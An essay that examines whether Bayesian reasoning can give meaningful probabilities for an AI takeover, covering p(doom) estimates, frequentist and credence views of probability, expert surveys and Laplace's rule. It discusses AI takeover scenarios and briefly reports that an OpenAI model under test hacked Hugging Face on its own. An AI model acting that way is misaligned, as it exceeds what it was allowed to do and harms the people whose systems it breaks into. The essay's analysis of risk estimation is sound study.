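# Can Bayesian Reasoning Give Meaningful Probabilities for an AI Takeover?

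## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Bayesian reasoning is a method for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. A person starts with a probability for some hypothesis (the prior) and asks how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true and if it were false (the likelihoods). Bayes' theorem combines these into a new probability (the posterior). Doctors use the method to interpret test results. Some people who work on AI use its vocabulary when they estimate how likely AI systems are to take control of the world from humanity or kill everyone in it. Their estimates range from almost zero to almost certain. Critics regard these figures as feelings expressed as numbers. Defenders reply that a number is an honest way to state a belief, and that evidence can improve it.

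The dispute reached the general public in September 2026. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), replied that he and his colleagues really do believe AI could kill all humans. CBS News quoted his estimate in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." The same day, a BBC interviewer asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning, about that number. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years*, Hinton called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" and 1% "very foolish", but added that "nobody really knows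 how to give a sensible estimate".

Several newspapers misattributed Hubinger's 10% estimate. The Canadian newspaper L'Express credited it to Coxon. The Irish Times, in *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), credited it to an unnamed "whistleblower" at Anthropic and moved the deadline to 2030. IBTimes Australia quoted both men's posts in *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill us all by the end of the decade, but he gave no percentage. Hubinger gave the 10% figure, with a deadline of about 2036. The 2030 version seems to combine the two posts. It makes the claim much stronger, because if the risk were spread evenly over Hubinger's ten years, a 10% chance by 2036 would mean only about 4% by 2030. Financial Express, in *'AI could kill all humans'*, pointed out that the estimate was Hubinger's own and not Anthropic's.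 He rates the risk from current models as low.

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes the chips behind many of the most advanced AI models. He dismissed Hinton's 10% estimate, saying that "just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific", as Geo News reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather'* (2026). Hinton answered that nobody can accurately calculate the risk of a technology that has never existed. That point applies to Hinton's own 10% as much as to Huang's earlier claim that the chance of extinction by 2030 was virtually nil. The economist Tim Harford, writing in the Financial Times that month, took up Hinton's admission and asked what a sensible estimate would look like.

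Superintelligence means an AI system smarter than the smartest humans. A takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will, whether or not people die. P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. Grey and Segerie (2025) warn in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, that people who quote a p(doom) mean different things by it. Some mean only extinction, while others include permanent loss of power or the collapse of civilisation. Many give no deadline, and there is no standard method for calculating the number.

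An AI takeover could cause human extinction, but either could happen without the other. AI systems could take control and leave humanity alive. A terrorist could also use an AI system to design a virus that kills everyone, even though no AI was ever in charge. So Hubinger's 10% is not a probability of takeover, and converting it into one requires further assumptions.

### Bayes' theorem and its inputs

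The mammogram example in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency* (Feufel, Keller and colleagues, 2023) shows how the theorem works. Suppose 1% of women have breast cancer, 90% of women with cancer test positive, and 9% of women without it also test positive. How likely is it that a woman who tests positive has cancer?

The sum is easiest in odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a prior of 1% makes odds of 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For the mammogram that is 90% divided by 9%, or 10. In odds form, Bayes' theorem is

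posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

or in symbols, with H for the hypothesis, E for the evidence, and P(E|H) for the probability of E given H,

P(H|E) / P(not H|E) = P(H) / P(not H) × P(E|H) / P(E|not H)

For the woman, 1/99 × 10 gives odds of 10 to 99, which is a probability of 10/109, or about 9%. Counting people gives the same answer. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 9 of those test positive. Of the 990 healthy women, 89 test positive. So 9 of the 98 women who test positive have cancer. The test has multiplied her odds by ten, but she still probably does not have the disease, because it is rare. People find this hard even when they are given every input. Feufel and colleagues gave 577 medical students two problems of this type. Before any training, about a third solved the one stated in percentages, and 68% solved the one stated in counts.

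Without a prior, the doctor can tell from the test result that the probability should rise, but not what it should be. A test with a likelihood ratio of 10 turns a prior of 0.1% into a posterior of about 1%, a prior of 10% into about 53%, and a prior of 50% into about 91%. The doctor could get any posterior short of complete certainty by choosing a suitable prior.

Removing a likelihood also leaves the answer undetermined. Suppose we know the 1% prior and that 90% of women with the disease test positive, but not how many healthy women do. If 90% of healthy women test positive, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the woman's chance of having the disease stays at 1%. If only 0.09% do, the ratio is 1,000 and her chance is about 91%.

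People outside medicine often forget to ask how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were false. CBS News reported that an OpenAI model under test hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, on its own in July 2026. Someone who expects an AI takeover may well feel that this is the kind of event that would precede one. At best, that feeling supplies the numerator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of such a break-in if AI eventually takes over. The denominator is the probability of such a break-in if AI never takes over. Without an estimate of that, we can't calculate the ratio or the posterior probability of a takeover.

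### Frequencies and degrees of belief

The 1% figure for women with breast cancer is a frequency, found by counting the cases in a population and dividing by its size. Insurers estimate the chance of a car accident in the same way. On the strictest version of the view that probabilities are frequencies, an event that can happen only once has no probability.

The 9% that a doctor gives to one particular woman is a different sort of number, since she either has cancer or does not. It is a credence, or degree of belief, about how strongly the doctor should expect cancer given what the doctor knows. In the mammogram case the credence comes from frequencies, so the two kinds of probability are easy to confuse. A p(doom) is also a credence, but it is not based on counted cases. *We're all going to die* (2026), an essay by a scholar of international relations, accepts such figures as subjective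 confidence levels but warns that reading them like lottery odds creates an illusion of precision.

### The critics' argument

Stated strictly, the case against these numbers has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Bayes' theorem needs a numerical prior and numerical likelihoods.
2. Nothing anyone has observed supplies these numbers for an AI takeover.
3. A verbal description of how a takeover might happen cannot supply them either.
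4. So the probability that comes out means nothing.

The argument draws on several critics. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* objects that people are putting probabilities on things for which they have no framework. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024, reposted in 2026) that neither past cases nor theory can justify the figures. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz writes in her book *Prophecy* (2026), as quoted in The Irish Times, that the predictions are all over the place "because we are clueless".

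Defenders accept that the theorem needs numbers but deny that this is a problem, because a prior does not have to come from a count. It can be any number between 0 and 1, as long as the person who holds it also accepts what follows from it. Hinton partly did this on television, when he would not defend 10% as the result of a calculation but was willing to rule out 1%. A person who rules out some numbers already has a credence, even if it is imprecise. A critic can fairly ask what justifies ruling out 1%, and the argument is then about evidence.

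The defenders argue that although nobody has seen an AI takeover, people have seen plenty of evidence that bears on one. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities* gave the example of aliens who see a moon-sized meteor coming straight at their planet, which no meteor has ever hit. They would hardly call their chances unknowable, because they know physics. The author accepted the example but rejected the parallel. Everyone agrees on how meteors work, so each new sighting pushes all observers towards the same answer, but with AI the mechanism itself is in dispute. If two rival accounts predict the history so far equally well, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and the evidence gives no reason to favour either.

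A coin shows how an agreed mechanism makes likelihoods easy to assign. *The humble cosmologist's P(doom) paradox*, another forum essay, considers how the first flip of a coin bears on a later one, and suggests going through every possible bias of the coin in turn. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the likelihood of a head is 70%, and likewise for any other bias. Nobody disputes this model of a coin, but no model of an AI takeover is accepted by both sides.

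Some evidence suggests that the disagreement is about the mechanism. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into their premises. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed about forecasts and about what causes what, but rarely about present facts. The finding covers only one podcast, and it doesn't fully support the critics, since the researchers assume that evidence can resolve disagreements about causes. A likelihood ratio of exactly 1 is also a strong claim, because every break-in, failed safeguard and new law would have to be equally probable under theories as different as "AI systems will seize control" and "institutions will keep them in check".

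Defenders of numerical estimates answer that verbal descriptions already imply numbers. Someone who calls a takeover "a real possibility" has ruled out one in a billion, and writing down a rough figure shows other people what the phrase left unstated. But two careful readers can go through the same story and arrive at 1% and 50%, and nothing in the story will show which of them misread it.

Even if all the premises are true, they show only that nobody can calculate the probability of a takeover from observed inputs. To conclude that such a probability means nothing, a critic must also assume that a probability has meaning only when it comes from such a calculation. Anyone who treats probabilities as degrees of belief rejects that assumption. But this doesn't fully answer the critic, because a sincere degree of belief can still be worthless to everyone except the person who holds it. Much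 therefore depends on whether "means nothing" is a claim that the probability expresses no real belief or that it is of no use to others.

### Four senses of "meaningful"

Probabilities are *coherent* if they obey the rules of probability, which means that no set of bets at those odds is guaranteed to lose money. Suppose a man gives a 10% probability to an AI takeover by 2036 and 95% to no takeover by then. He would pay 10 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the takeover happens, and 95 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. He would then have spent $1.05 to collect exactly $1 either way. Lowering the 95% to 90% would make his probabilities coherent. Coherence is a weak requirement that even opposite estimates can meet. Grey and Segerie list one below 0.01%, from the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, and one of 99.9%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and both can be coherent.

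A probability is *grounded* if the evidence brings reasonable people with different starting points close to it. The 9% from the mammogram is grounded. So is the chance that a known asteroid will hit the Earth, because astronomers keep measuring its orbit and their estimates converge even if they began far apart. *Unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities* uses "canonical" to mean nearly the same thing. The critics' premises are strongest as an argument that p(doom) is not grounded. Grounded inputs do not guarantee a coherent conclusion, though. A doctor may know all the statistics for the mammogram and still tell her patient that she has a 90% chance of cancer, which contradicts those statistics.

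A probability is *testable* if it comes from a method or person whose other forecasts can be scored against outcomes. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made the study of forecasting rigorous by tying each prediction to an objective measure and a deadline, and then waiting. Harford remarks that waiting is not a satisfactory test when the prediction is the death of all humans. The forecaster has to be tested on other predictions instead. A racing tipster with ten years of scored results gives testable probabilities even if he cannot explain any of his picks, so a probability can be testable when nobody can see what it is based on.

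Finally, a probability is *useful* if it is exact enough to change or settle a decision. Hinton now defends his own figure this way. In a Guardian interview, which DoNews relayed in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), he explained that he is not predicting anything and gives a number to convey that the risk is serious, since nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over. The comparison works because a passenger would also refuse at 3%, so an estimate much too loose to count as grounded can still settle the decision. Governments are in a harder position, and Narayanan and Kapoor object that a state which restricts people's freedom because of a number owes them a justification for it. A grounded probability may also not be useful, because if the evidence only narrows a risk to between 2% and 20%, a person who would act only above 10% still does not know what to do.

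## Whether a one-off event can have a probability

People who think of probability as a frequency doubt that an AI takeover has a probability, because it can happen at most once. Scott Alexander's blog post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* illustrates their objection with an urn that holds 400 white balls and 600 black ones. The chance of drawing a white ball is 40%, and anyone can check this by drawing repeatedly. Nobody can do the same for questions such as whether people will land on Mars before 2050 or whether AI will destroy humanity this century. Alexander thinks these events have probabilities anyway.

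### Probabilities as betting prices

The classic argument for his side dates from the 1920s, when the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring how strongly people believe things by the bets they would accept. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian statistician, developed the same idea independently. If a ticket pays $1 if some event happens and nothing if it doesn't, your credence in the event is the price at which you would be equally happy to buy or sell the ticket, so a price of 30 cents means a credence of 30%. The event doesn't have to be repeated for this to work. Ramsey thought that we make such bets all the time, and that a person who goes to the station is betting that the train will run.

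If these prices are incoherent, a bookmaker can profit from them whatever happens. Suppose a woman gives 60% to an AI takeover by 2036 and also 60% to no takeover by then. A bookmaker sells her a ticket on each outcome for 60 cents, and a ticket pays $1 if its outcome happens. Exactly one ticket will pay, so she spends $1.20 and gets back $1. If she gave 40% to each, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from her for 80 cents and collect $1. If her prices for an event and its negation are p and q, the bookmaker makes p + q − 1 on each pair he sells her or 1 − p − q on each pair he buys, so he can guarantee a profit unless p + q = 1.

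Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Similar bets can guarantee a loss for people who break the other rules of probability, for example by rating a takeover that starts with a cyberattack as more likely than a takeover of any kind.

The argument assumes that the woman has a single price for each ticket, at which she would both buy and sell. Vaden Masrani, who did his doctorate in machine learning, rejects that assumption. In November 2024 he and Ben Chugg, a doctoral student in statistics, debated Liron Shapira, a software entrepreneur who has expected AI to end in disaster since 2007. When Shapira asked whether the chance of human extinction within a century was more than one in a million, Masrani answered that numbers are meaningless. He was willing to say how strongly he believed something, and he put AI doom in the same category as the Rapture. He objected similarly to Cox's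 theorem, another proof that rational beliefs must follow the rules of probability, because it assumes that the strength of a belief is a number, and people who don't accept that can ignore the conclusion.

Shapira then offered a bet. The 2024 presidential election was still undecided, and he asked whether they would stake $10 against his $1,000 on whichever candidate they liked. Chugg said yes. The bet is worth taking only if the candidate has more than about a 1% chance of winning (10 divided by 1,010), so by Ramsey's standard Chugg had revealed a credence of at least that much. He also agreed that if Shapira kept lowering the $1,000, at some point he would refuse. De Finetti would have used the odds at that point to define Chugg's probability. Chugg replied that anyone can do this arithmetic afterwards, but that the result is very different from what statisticians calculate from well-defined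 data, and that using one name for both does harm. He is right that the first has much less evidence behind it, but that makes it poorly grounded, not meaningless. He could also have said that the price at which he stops buying the bet may be lower than the price at which he starts selling it, in which case his belief is a range.

People can put a price even on extinction, although, as Shapira points out, someone who bet on it and won couldn't collect. His solution is to take the money first. He offered to borrow $1,000 and repay double, plus 5% interest, in 20 years. Suppose that means double the repayment on an ordinary 5% loan. His lender would then get about $5,300 if the world still exists, compared with about $2,650 from an ordinary loan. The two loans are worth the same at a 50% chance of extinction, which is roughly the chance Shapira gives for that date.

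Coherence isn't enough to make a probability a good estimate, since it allows both 0.001% and 99%. *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, one of the letters Masrani wrote in an exchange with a defender of credences, includes a parody that fits this point. The philosopher Toby Ord starts from a view he attributes to experts, that AI agents have about a one in two chance of outperforming humans at almost every task within a century. Masrani imagines an expert who puts the chance at 0.00001% instead, and a heckler, more expert than either of them, who puts it at over a thousand times one half. Coherence rules out only the heckler's figure, because a probability can't be more than 1.

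### The growth of knowledge

Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, made the more ambitious objection that nobody can predict the course of history. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he attacked the belief that history follows laws from which we can forecast it, a belief he associated with both fascism and communism. Masrani's *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* quotes the core of his argument. Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow, because a person who could say today what we will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it.

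According to *David Deutsch on How to Think About the Future*, the Oxford physicist considers it invalid even to use the concept of probability for the future of civilisation, since we don't know the possible outcomes or what options people will have. When Joe Walker asked him in *Against Bayesianism* why that future is unpredictable, Deutsch gave the example of a person in 1900 trying to forecast energy production. That person would have left out nuclear power, because scientists had only just discovered radioactivity. Even if told that nuclear power was coming, the forecaster might have wrongly concluded that it would replace fossil fuels and that global warming would never happen, because nobody in 1900 foresaw an environmental movement that would oppose nuclear power.

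*Refuting longtermism with Fermat's Last Theorem* adds the case of the mathematician Andrew Wiles. On the morning of 19 September 1994, he was close to giving up on repairing his proof of the theorem when he suddenly saw how to do it. This only shows that even the person best placed to judge can be very wrong about how near a discovery is. Anyone could have bet that morning on whether Wiles would succeed, and the corrected proof would have settled the bet.

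Deutsch's example is better, because the forecaster in 1900 didn't have the idea of nuclear power and so couldn't have priced a ticket on it. People can already describe an AI takeover, but not all the discoveries that might cause or prevent one, such as a way of making AI systems reliably obedient that nobody has thought of yet. Anyone who assigns a credence to a takeover has to allow for things they can't list, which is a good reason to distrust that credence. Still, a person in 1900 could have bet sensibly that coal would stop being the main source of energy within a century, without knowing what would replace it.

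Popper himself accepted predictions that certain developments will take place under certain conditions, and he ruled out historical forecasts only to the extent that new knowledge affects the outcome. Max Daniel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used this point in a reply to Masrani, arguing that forecasting the climate in 2100 and forecasting dangerous AI differ only in degree, since both rely on laws and trends. Masrani answered that laws hold everywhere and always, which is why astronomers can predict that Halley's Comet will return in 2061, but trends stop. His example was that a child who is one foot tall at one and two feet tall at two will not be fifty feet tall at fifty. He thinks people who forecast superintelligence by projecting the growth of computing power make the same mistake of treating a trend as a law.

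Masrani is right about trends, but climate projections need them too. We can use physics to calculate how much a given amount of carbon dioxide will warm the planet, but how much people will emit by 2100 depends partly on technology that nobody has invented yet. Climate scientists therefore calculate the warming for several emission paths, which is the kind of conditional prediction that Popper allowed. AI researchers can likewise ask how likely a takeover is if companies build systems that outperform people at everything and can't verify those systems' goals. To estimate the overall chance of a takeover, they would still need the probability that those conditions are met.

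Deutsch's argument, applied strictly, also rules out numbers that the critics accept. He told Walker that our prediction of the orbit of Mars will be correct only if nothing intervenes, and that we can't know which parts of the future human knowledge will affect. That uncertainty must extend to the chance of an asteroid impact in the next century, because people may learn to deflect asteroids. Yet asteroids are Chugg's own example of a risk that people can put numbers on, since astronomers have counts and a physical model. If unforeseeable discoveries don't invalidate the asteroid estimate, they can't be enough to rule out an estimate for AI, so the difference has to lie in the counts and the model.

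The argument also counts against optimism, because if nobody can assess a future that depends on new knowledge, nobody can assess it as safe. Yet when Shapira compared humanity to someone crossing a bridge and asked whether the bridge was solid or rickety, Masrani said that he was an optimist and didn't think it would collapse.

Masrani also borrowed Popper's argument that scientists don't look for highly probable theories. The more a claim commits you to, the less probable it is, so "today is Monday and it is raining" is less probable than "today is Monday". Scientists prize bold theories like Einstein's, which commit them to a great deal. If they wanted high probability, they could settle for tautologies. This may be a good reason not to rank scientific theories by probability, but a person who asks about a takeover wants to know whether it will happen, not to find a bold theory.

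### Risk, uncertainty and small worlds

Masrani and Chugg are angriest about a comparison in Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in 10 from AI and about 1 in 1,000,000 from an asteroid or comet. Masrani said that the word "probability" means two different things here, and that the comparison misleads readers. He and Chugg object to putting estimates made without data on the same scale as estimates based on data. They don't hold that all probabilities are frequencies, and they explain why in *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, an episode of their podcast that answers Alexander's essay.

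The economist Frank Knight drew a similar line in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for chances that people can measure. A champagne maker doesn't know which bottles will burst but knows what share of them will, and can treat the loss as a fixed cost. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases too unusual to group with others, such as a manufacturer's decision to enlarge his factory. In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), John Kay and Mervyn King complain that economists have ignored this distinction for decades. They want people who can't list what might happen to ask "What is going on here?" instead of calculating.

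A Bayesian can accept Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty as one between good and bad evidence without concluding that people facing uncertainty have no credences. Knight himself noticed that a businessman makes the best estimate he can and then often estimates how likely it is to be right. Ord's two figures are both odds at which he would bet, so he can compare them. But he should warn readers that new evidence could move one much further than the other.

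Leonard Savage, an American statistician, is a more awkward case for Bayesians because he was one himself. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he proved that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms of consistency acts as if they assigned a probability to every event and a value to every outcome, and chose the action with the highest expected value. Bayesian decision theory still rests largely on that proof. But Savage thought the theory made sense only in "small worlds", where you know in advance everything that might happen and every plan you might follow. In a large world, you have to leave some decisions until later. He thought people couldn't fully plan even a picnic or a game of chess in advance.

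The economist Ken Binmore builds on this distinction in *Rational Decisions*. High finance and the macroeconomy are large worlds, and in Binmore's view people who apply Bayesian decision theory to them act as if they had solved the problem of how science learns from experience. An AI takeover surely belongs to a large world too. A Bayesian can reply that any yes-or-no question defines a small world with two states, here takeover and no takeover. Those two states are enough for a bet, but a government choosing a law also needs to know what each law would lead to, and nobody can list all the possible consequences.

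Shapira answers this kind of problem by treating Bayesian reasoning as an ideal to approximate. A chess program that searched every possible move would play perfectly but take longer than the lifetime of the universe, and describing it was still progress towards good chess programs. Chess has fixed rules, though. Chugg pointed out that people come up with hypotheses they had never considered and then have to rearrange all their old probabilities to make room, and Bayes' theorem has no rule for doing that.

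The economic theorists Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler argued in 2009 that it is not always rational to satisfy Savage's axioms. They think beliefs should be justified as well as coherent. Without information, the choice of a prior is arbitrary, and they consider it more rational to admit this than to pretend to have a basis for one. In Schmeidler's example, you have tossed one coin many times and found it fair, and you know nothing about another. You may well give heads a 50% probability on both, yet prefer to bet on the coin you know.

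Alexander draws the opposite lesson from much the same example. Heads gets a probability of 50% both for a coin you know is fair and for a coin you know is biased, but not in which direction. He sees no problem with this, because a probability doesn't have to describe how much you know. Both sides can be right. 50% is sensible for a single flip of the biased coin, but after ten heads in a row you would abandon that estimate, while you would keep it for the fair coin. A p(doom) is much more like the estimate for the biased coin, but a listener who hears only the number can't tell.

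### Deciding without a number

Alexander argues that people who refuse to give a probability still have to act. In a scene of his that Masrani quotes in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, NASA tells the president that an alien spacecraft will land within 24 hours. The president replies that he has no model of the possible outcomes, so he can't say whether to alert the military, send linguists or stop an ally from firing a missile at the spacecraft. Alexander says a real president would act, probably by alerting the military and leaving the banana plantations alone, and that this shows he thinks the aliens are more likely to attack than to ask for bananas.

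Masrani denies that the decision implies a probability. The president would think of some options, ask his advisers to criticise them, think of better ones and choose whatever survived the criticism. He would reject alerting the plantations because it wouldn't accomplish anything. Masrani adds that weighing a fixed list of options misses the most important part of deciding, which is coming up with new ones. For example, when a friend asked him whether to quit a job, he suggested going part-time or taking a leave of absence.

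That is good advice, and a Bayesian can follow it. But "that wouldn't accomplish anything" is already a judgement about what is likely. Suppose an attack on an unprepared country would do a thousand times as much harm as the alert, and the alert would prevent it. Then the alert is worth ordering only if the chance of an attack is above 1 in 1,000. The president's decision shows only whether he thinks the chance is above or below that. So Alexander is right that decisions reveal something about probabilities, though Masrani is right that they needn't reveal a number. Masrani's own views are an example. In the letter he writes that he cares about the risks of unaligned AI, and that his first decision, to do nothing, didn't survive criticism. In the debate with Shapira he called superintelligence science fiction nonsense. He gave no probability either time, but he can hardly have thought the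 danger equally likely both times.

### What counts as the event

A person can't price a bet without knowing what would make it pay out. To check that a question is clear, decision analysts use the clairvoyant test, an idea associated with Ronald Howard of Stanford. They imagine a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the past and the future but won't interpret a vague question. If she could answer yes or no, the question is clear enough to have a probability.

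"No human being is alive on 1 January 2100" passes the clairvoyant test. "AI causes human extinction" is harder, because the clairvoyant needs a rule for what counts as a cause. For example, the rule would have to settle whether AI caused the extinction if two governments started a nuclear war after an AI system raised a false alarm.

"AI kills 10% of people" also needs a starting population and a time limit. About 60 million people die every year, so ordinary deaths alone would reach a tenth of today's population in less than 15 years. Over five years they come to about 4%, so a five-year limit would make a catastrophe stand out, though someone would still have to decide how many deaths AI caused.

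Philosophers often define an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential. The LessWrong essayist who contrasted AI with a meteor observes that no finite record could confirm such a loss, because however long humanity has been powerless, it might still recover later. A computer program that sorts simulated futures into "doom" and "not doom" has to stop at some point, so it will misclassify some of them. The clairvoyant doesn't have this problem, because she can see the whole future. But she has trouble judging whether humanity lost its "potential", because that depends on what humanity could have become, and she knows only what it does become.

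The word "lasting" in the definition of a takeover has a similar weakness. A forecaster could replace it with "for at least ten years", which would exclude a takeover that lasted nine but would let people eventually settle the bet.

Two expert panels gave very different probabilities of an AI catastrophe by 2030, and most of the difference may come from how they defined a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study by MIT and the University of Queensland, in which experts answered anonymously, read each other's reasons and revised their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk. Assuming nobody takes new precautions, they gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.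 The LEAP panel, another group of experts, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%.

LEAP defines a catastrophe as the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. The Delphi study requires only a million deaths, $100 billion of damage even with no deaths (less than Hurricane Katrina caused), or civilisation-scale harm to something intangible like privacy or democracy. One person could coherently assign 21.5% to the Delphi study's catastrophe and 0.3% to LEAP's, because the rules of probability require only that the broader event be at least as likely as the narrower one it contains. The Delphi study's summary page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gives the result for 18 of the 24 risks as its first takeaway and defines catastrophe further down. Someone who stops at the takeaway could easily imagine hundreds of millions of deaths.

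The clairvoyant could count the deaths and the dollars in the Delphi study, but she couldn't say whether "authoritarian lock-in" had happened by 2030. She would also have trouble assigning a disaster to one of the 24 risks, because some, such as "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", overlap. A footnote defines "severe" losses as $100 million to $10 billion and "catastrophic" losses as starting at $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion is neither.

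Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. They warn that small changes to the severity scale could push a risk across the 10% line, and they warn against combining the 18 figures. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. But nobody asked the experts to estimate that combined chance, and the catastrophes would probably be correlated.

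AI misalignment is the risk on the list closest to a takeover. The experts gave it a 9% chance of catastrophe by 2030 even if companies and governments take sensible precautions. That isn't their probability of a takeover, because a misaligned system that cost its owners $100 billion and was then switched off would also count as a catastrophe.

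## Where a prior could come from

A Bayesian needs a prior before counting any evidence, even when forecasters have agreed on a question that a clairvoyant could answer, such as whether AI systems will gain control over humanity by the end of 2051 and keep it for at least ten years. The doctor in the mammogram example took her prior from a count of women with cancer. There are no past AI takeovers to count, so people have looked for a prior in similar events, the time that has passed without a takeover, rules for dividing probability among the possible outcomes, and expert opinion.

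### Similar events

An insurer estimating the chance that a driver will crash looks at how often similar drivers have crashed. The insurer has to choose this group, called the reference class, which could be people in the same city or people of the same age with the same type of car. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that a different choice might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurance company can tolerate.

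Some researchers argue that no class of past events is similar enough to human extinction caused by AI to supply a prior. Forecasters have tried the extinction of animal species, past upheavals such as the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people at once. None of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties. The same problem applies to an AI takeover, which is a loss of control. Mammal species last roughly a million years on average, so treating humanity as a typical mammal gives about a 1 in 40,000 chance of extinction in the next 25 years. But that rate comes from species that didn't build machines, so it leaves out the risk from AI.

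Tetlock thinks that events stop looking unique once someone asks what they are examples of. In 2015 no country had ever left the euro, but a Greek exit would have been a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement and a forced currency conversion, all of which had happened many times. He defends the same approach for the collapse of the Soviet Union. Narayanan and Kapoor quote him and agree that uniqueness is a matter of degree and that even car insurers have no single correct reference class. But they think that extinction from AI is far more unusual than anything in Tetlock's examples.

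An AI takeover also belongs to several classes. A forecaster who treats it as one group using better technology to gain control over another gets a high prior, because that has happened many times, as in colonial conquests. One who treats it as a new technology ending human self-government gets a low prior, because no past invention has done that. The classes for the Greek exit also give different priors, but political forecasters answer hundreds of questions of that type and can learn from their scores which classes to trust. Forecasters can't learn this about takeovers because they have no comparable set of scored questions.

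An event without precedent can still have a well-founded probability. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, yet Narayanan and Kapoor accept estimates of that risk. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know how impact frequency falls as energy rises, so they can extrapolate to larger ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky with dust and ruin harvests worldwide.

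This works because asteroids are a purely physical system. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal applies the same method to human behaviour to show that the answer isn't credible. Researchers listed more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years and found that the number of deaths followed a regular curve. Extending that curve to the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause extinction in the next 50 years. But the data cover only three factors of ten in the number of deaths, and the extension covers seven more. If the curve bent down only slightly, the answer could be a thousand times lower, and its slope varied a lot during those 50 years. AI has killed far fewer people than terrorists have, so the same exercise for AI would have even less data. It would also describe today's systems, not the future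 ones that people worry about.

A good theory can give a probability without a count of past cases. In Narayanan and Kapoor's example, Sherlock Holmes announces that the chance of catching a suspect is exactly two in three. He has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a jewel hidden in one of them, so the only thing he doesn't know is which bust. Some researchers have tried to build a similar theory for AI by estimating how much computation a human brain does and assuming that a machine would need about as much. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these assumptions much weaker than the physics of asteroids. Even if the assumptions were right, they would help estimate when human-level AI will arrive, but not whether people would lose control of it.

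### Years without a takeover

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising each day, and that before any sunrises are seen, every value of this chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After N sunrises in a row, the chance of another is (N + 1) / (N + 2). The person reasons as if they had seen two extra days, one with a sunrise and one without.

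The same sum works for things that have never happened. After n years without a takeover, the chance of getting through the next year without one is (n + 1) / (n + 2), the chance for the year after that is (n + 2) / (n + 3), and so on. When we multiply these fractions over m years, everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator, which leaves (n + 1) / (n + m + 1). The chance of a takeover within m years is therefore

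m / (n + m + 1)

This method requires a start date but no theory of AI. Researchers usually date the field of AI from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. That makes 70 years without a takeover, and the chance of one in the next 25 years is 25/96, or about 26%. If we count from 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, there have been 4 years without a takeover and the chance is 25/30, or about 83%. If we count the 300,000 years Homo sapiens has existed, the chance is about 0.008%.

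Each start date depends on an assumption about when an AI takeover became possible. Counting from the Stone Age means treating years without computers as evidence about what computers will do. Counting from 1956 means assuming that the mainframes of the 1960s were as likely to seize control as the systems of the 2040s will be. Starting in 2022 avoids both mistakes but leaves only four years of data, so the answer comes almost entirely from Laplace's starting point, which gives an implausible 50% chance of takeover in the first year and 91% within ten years.

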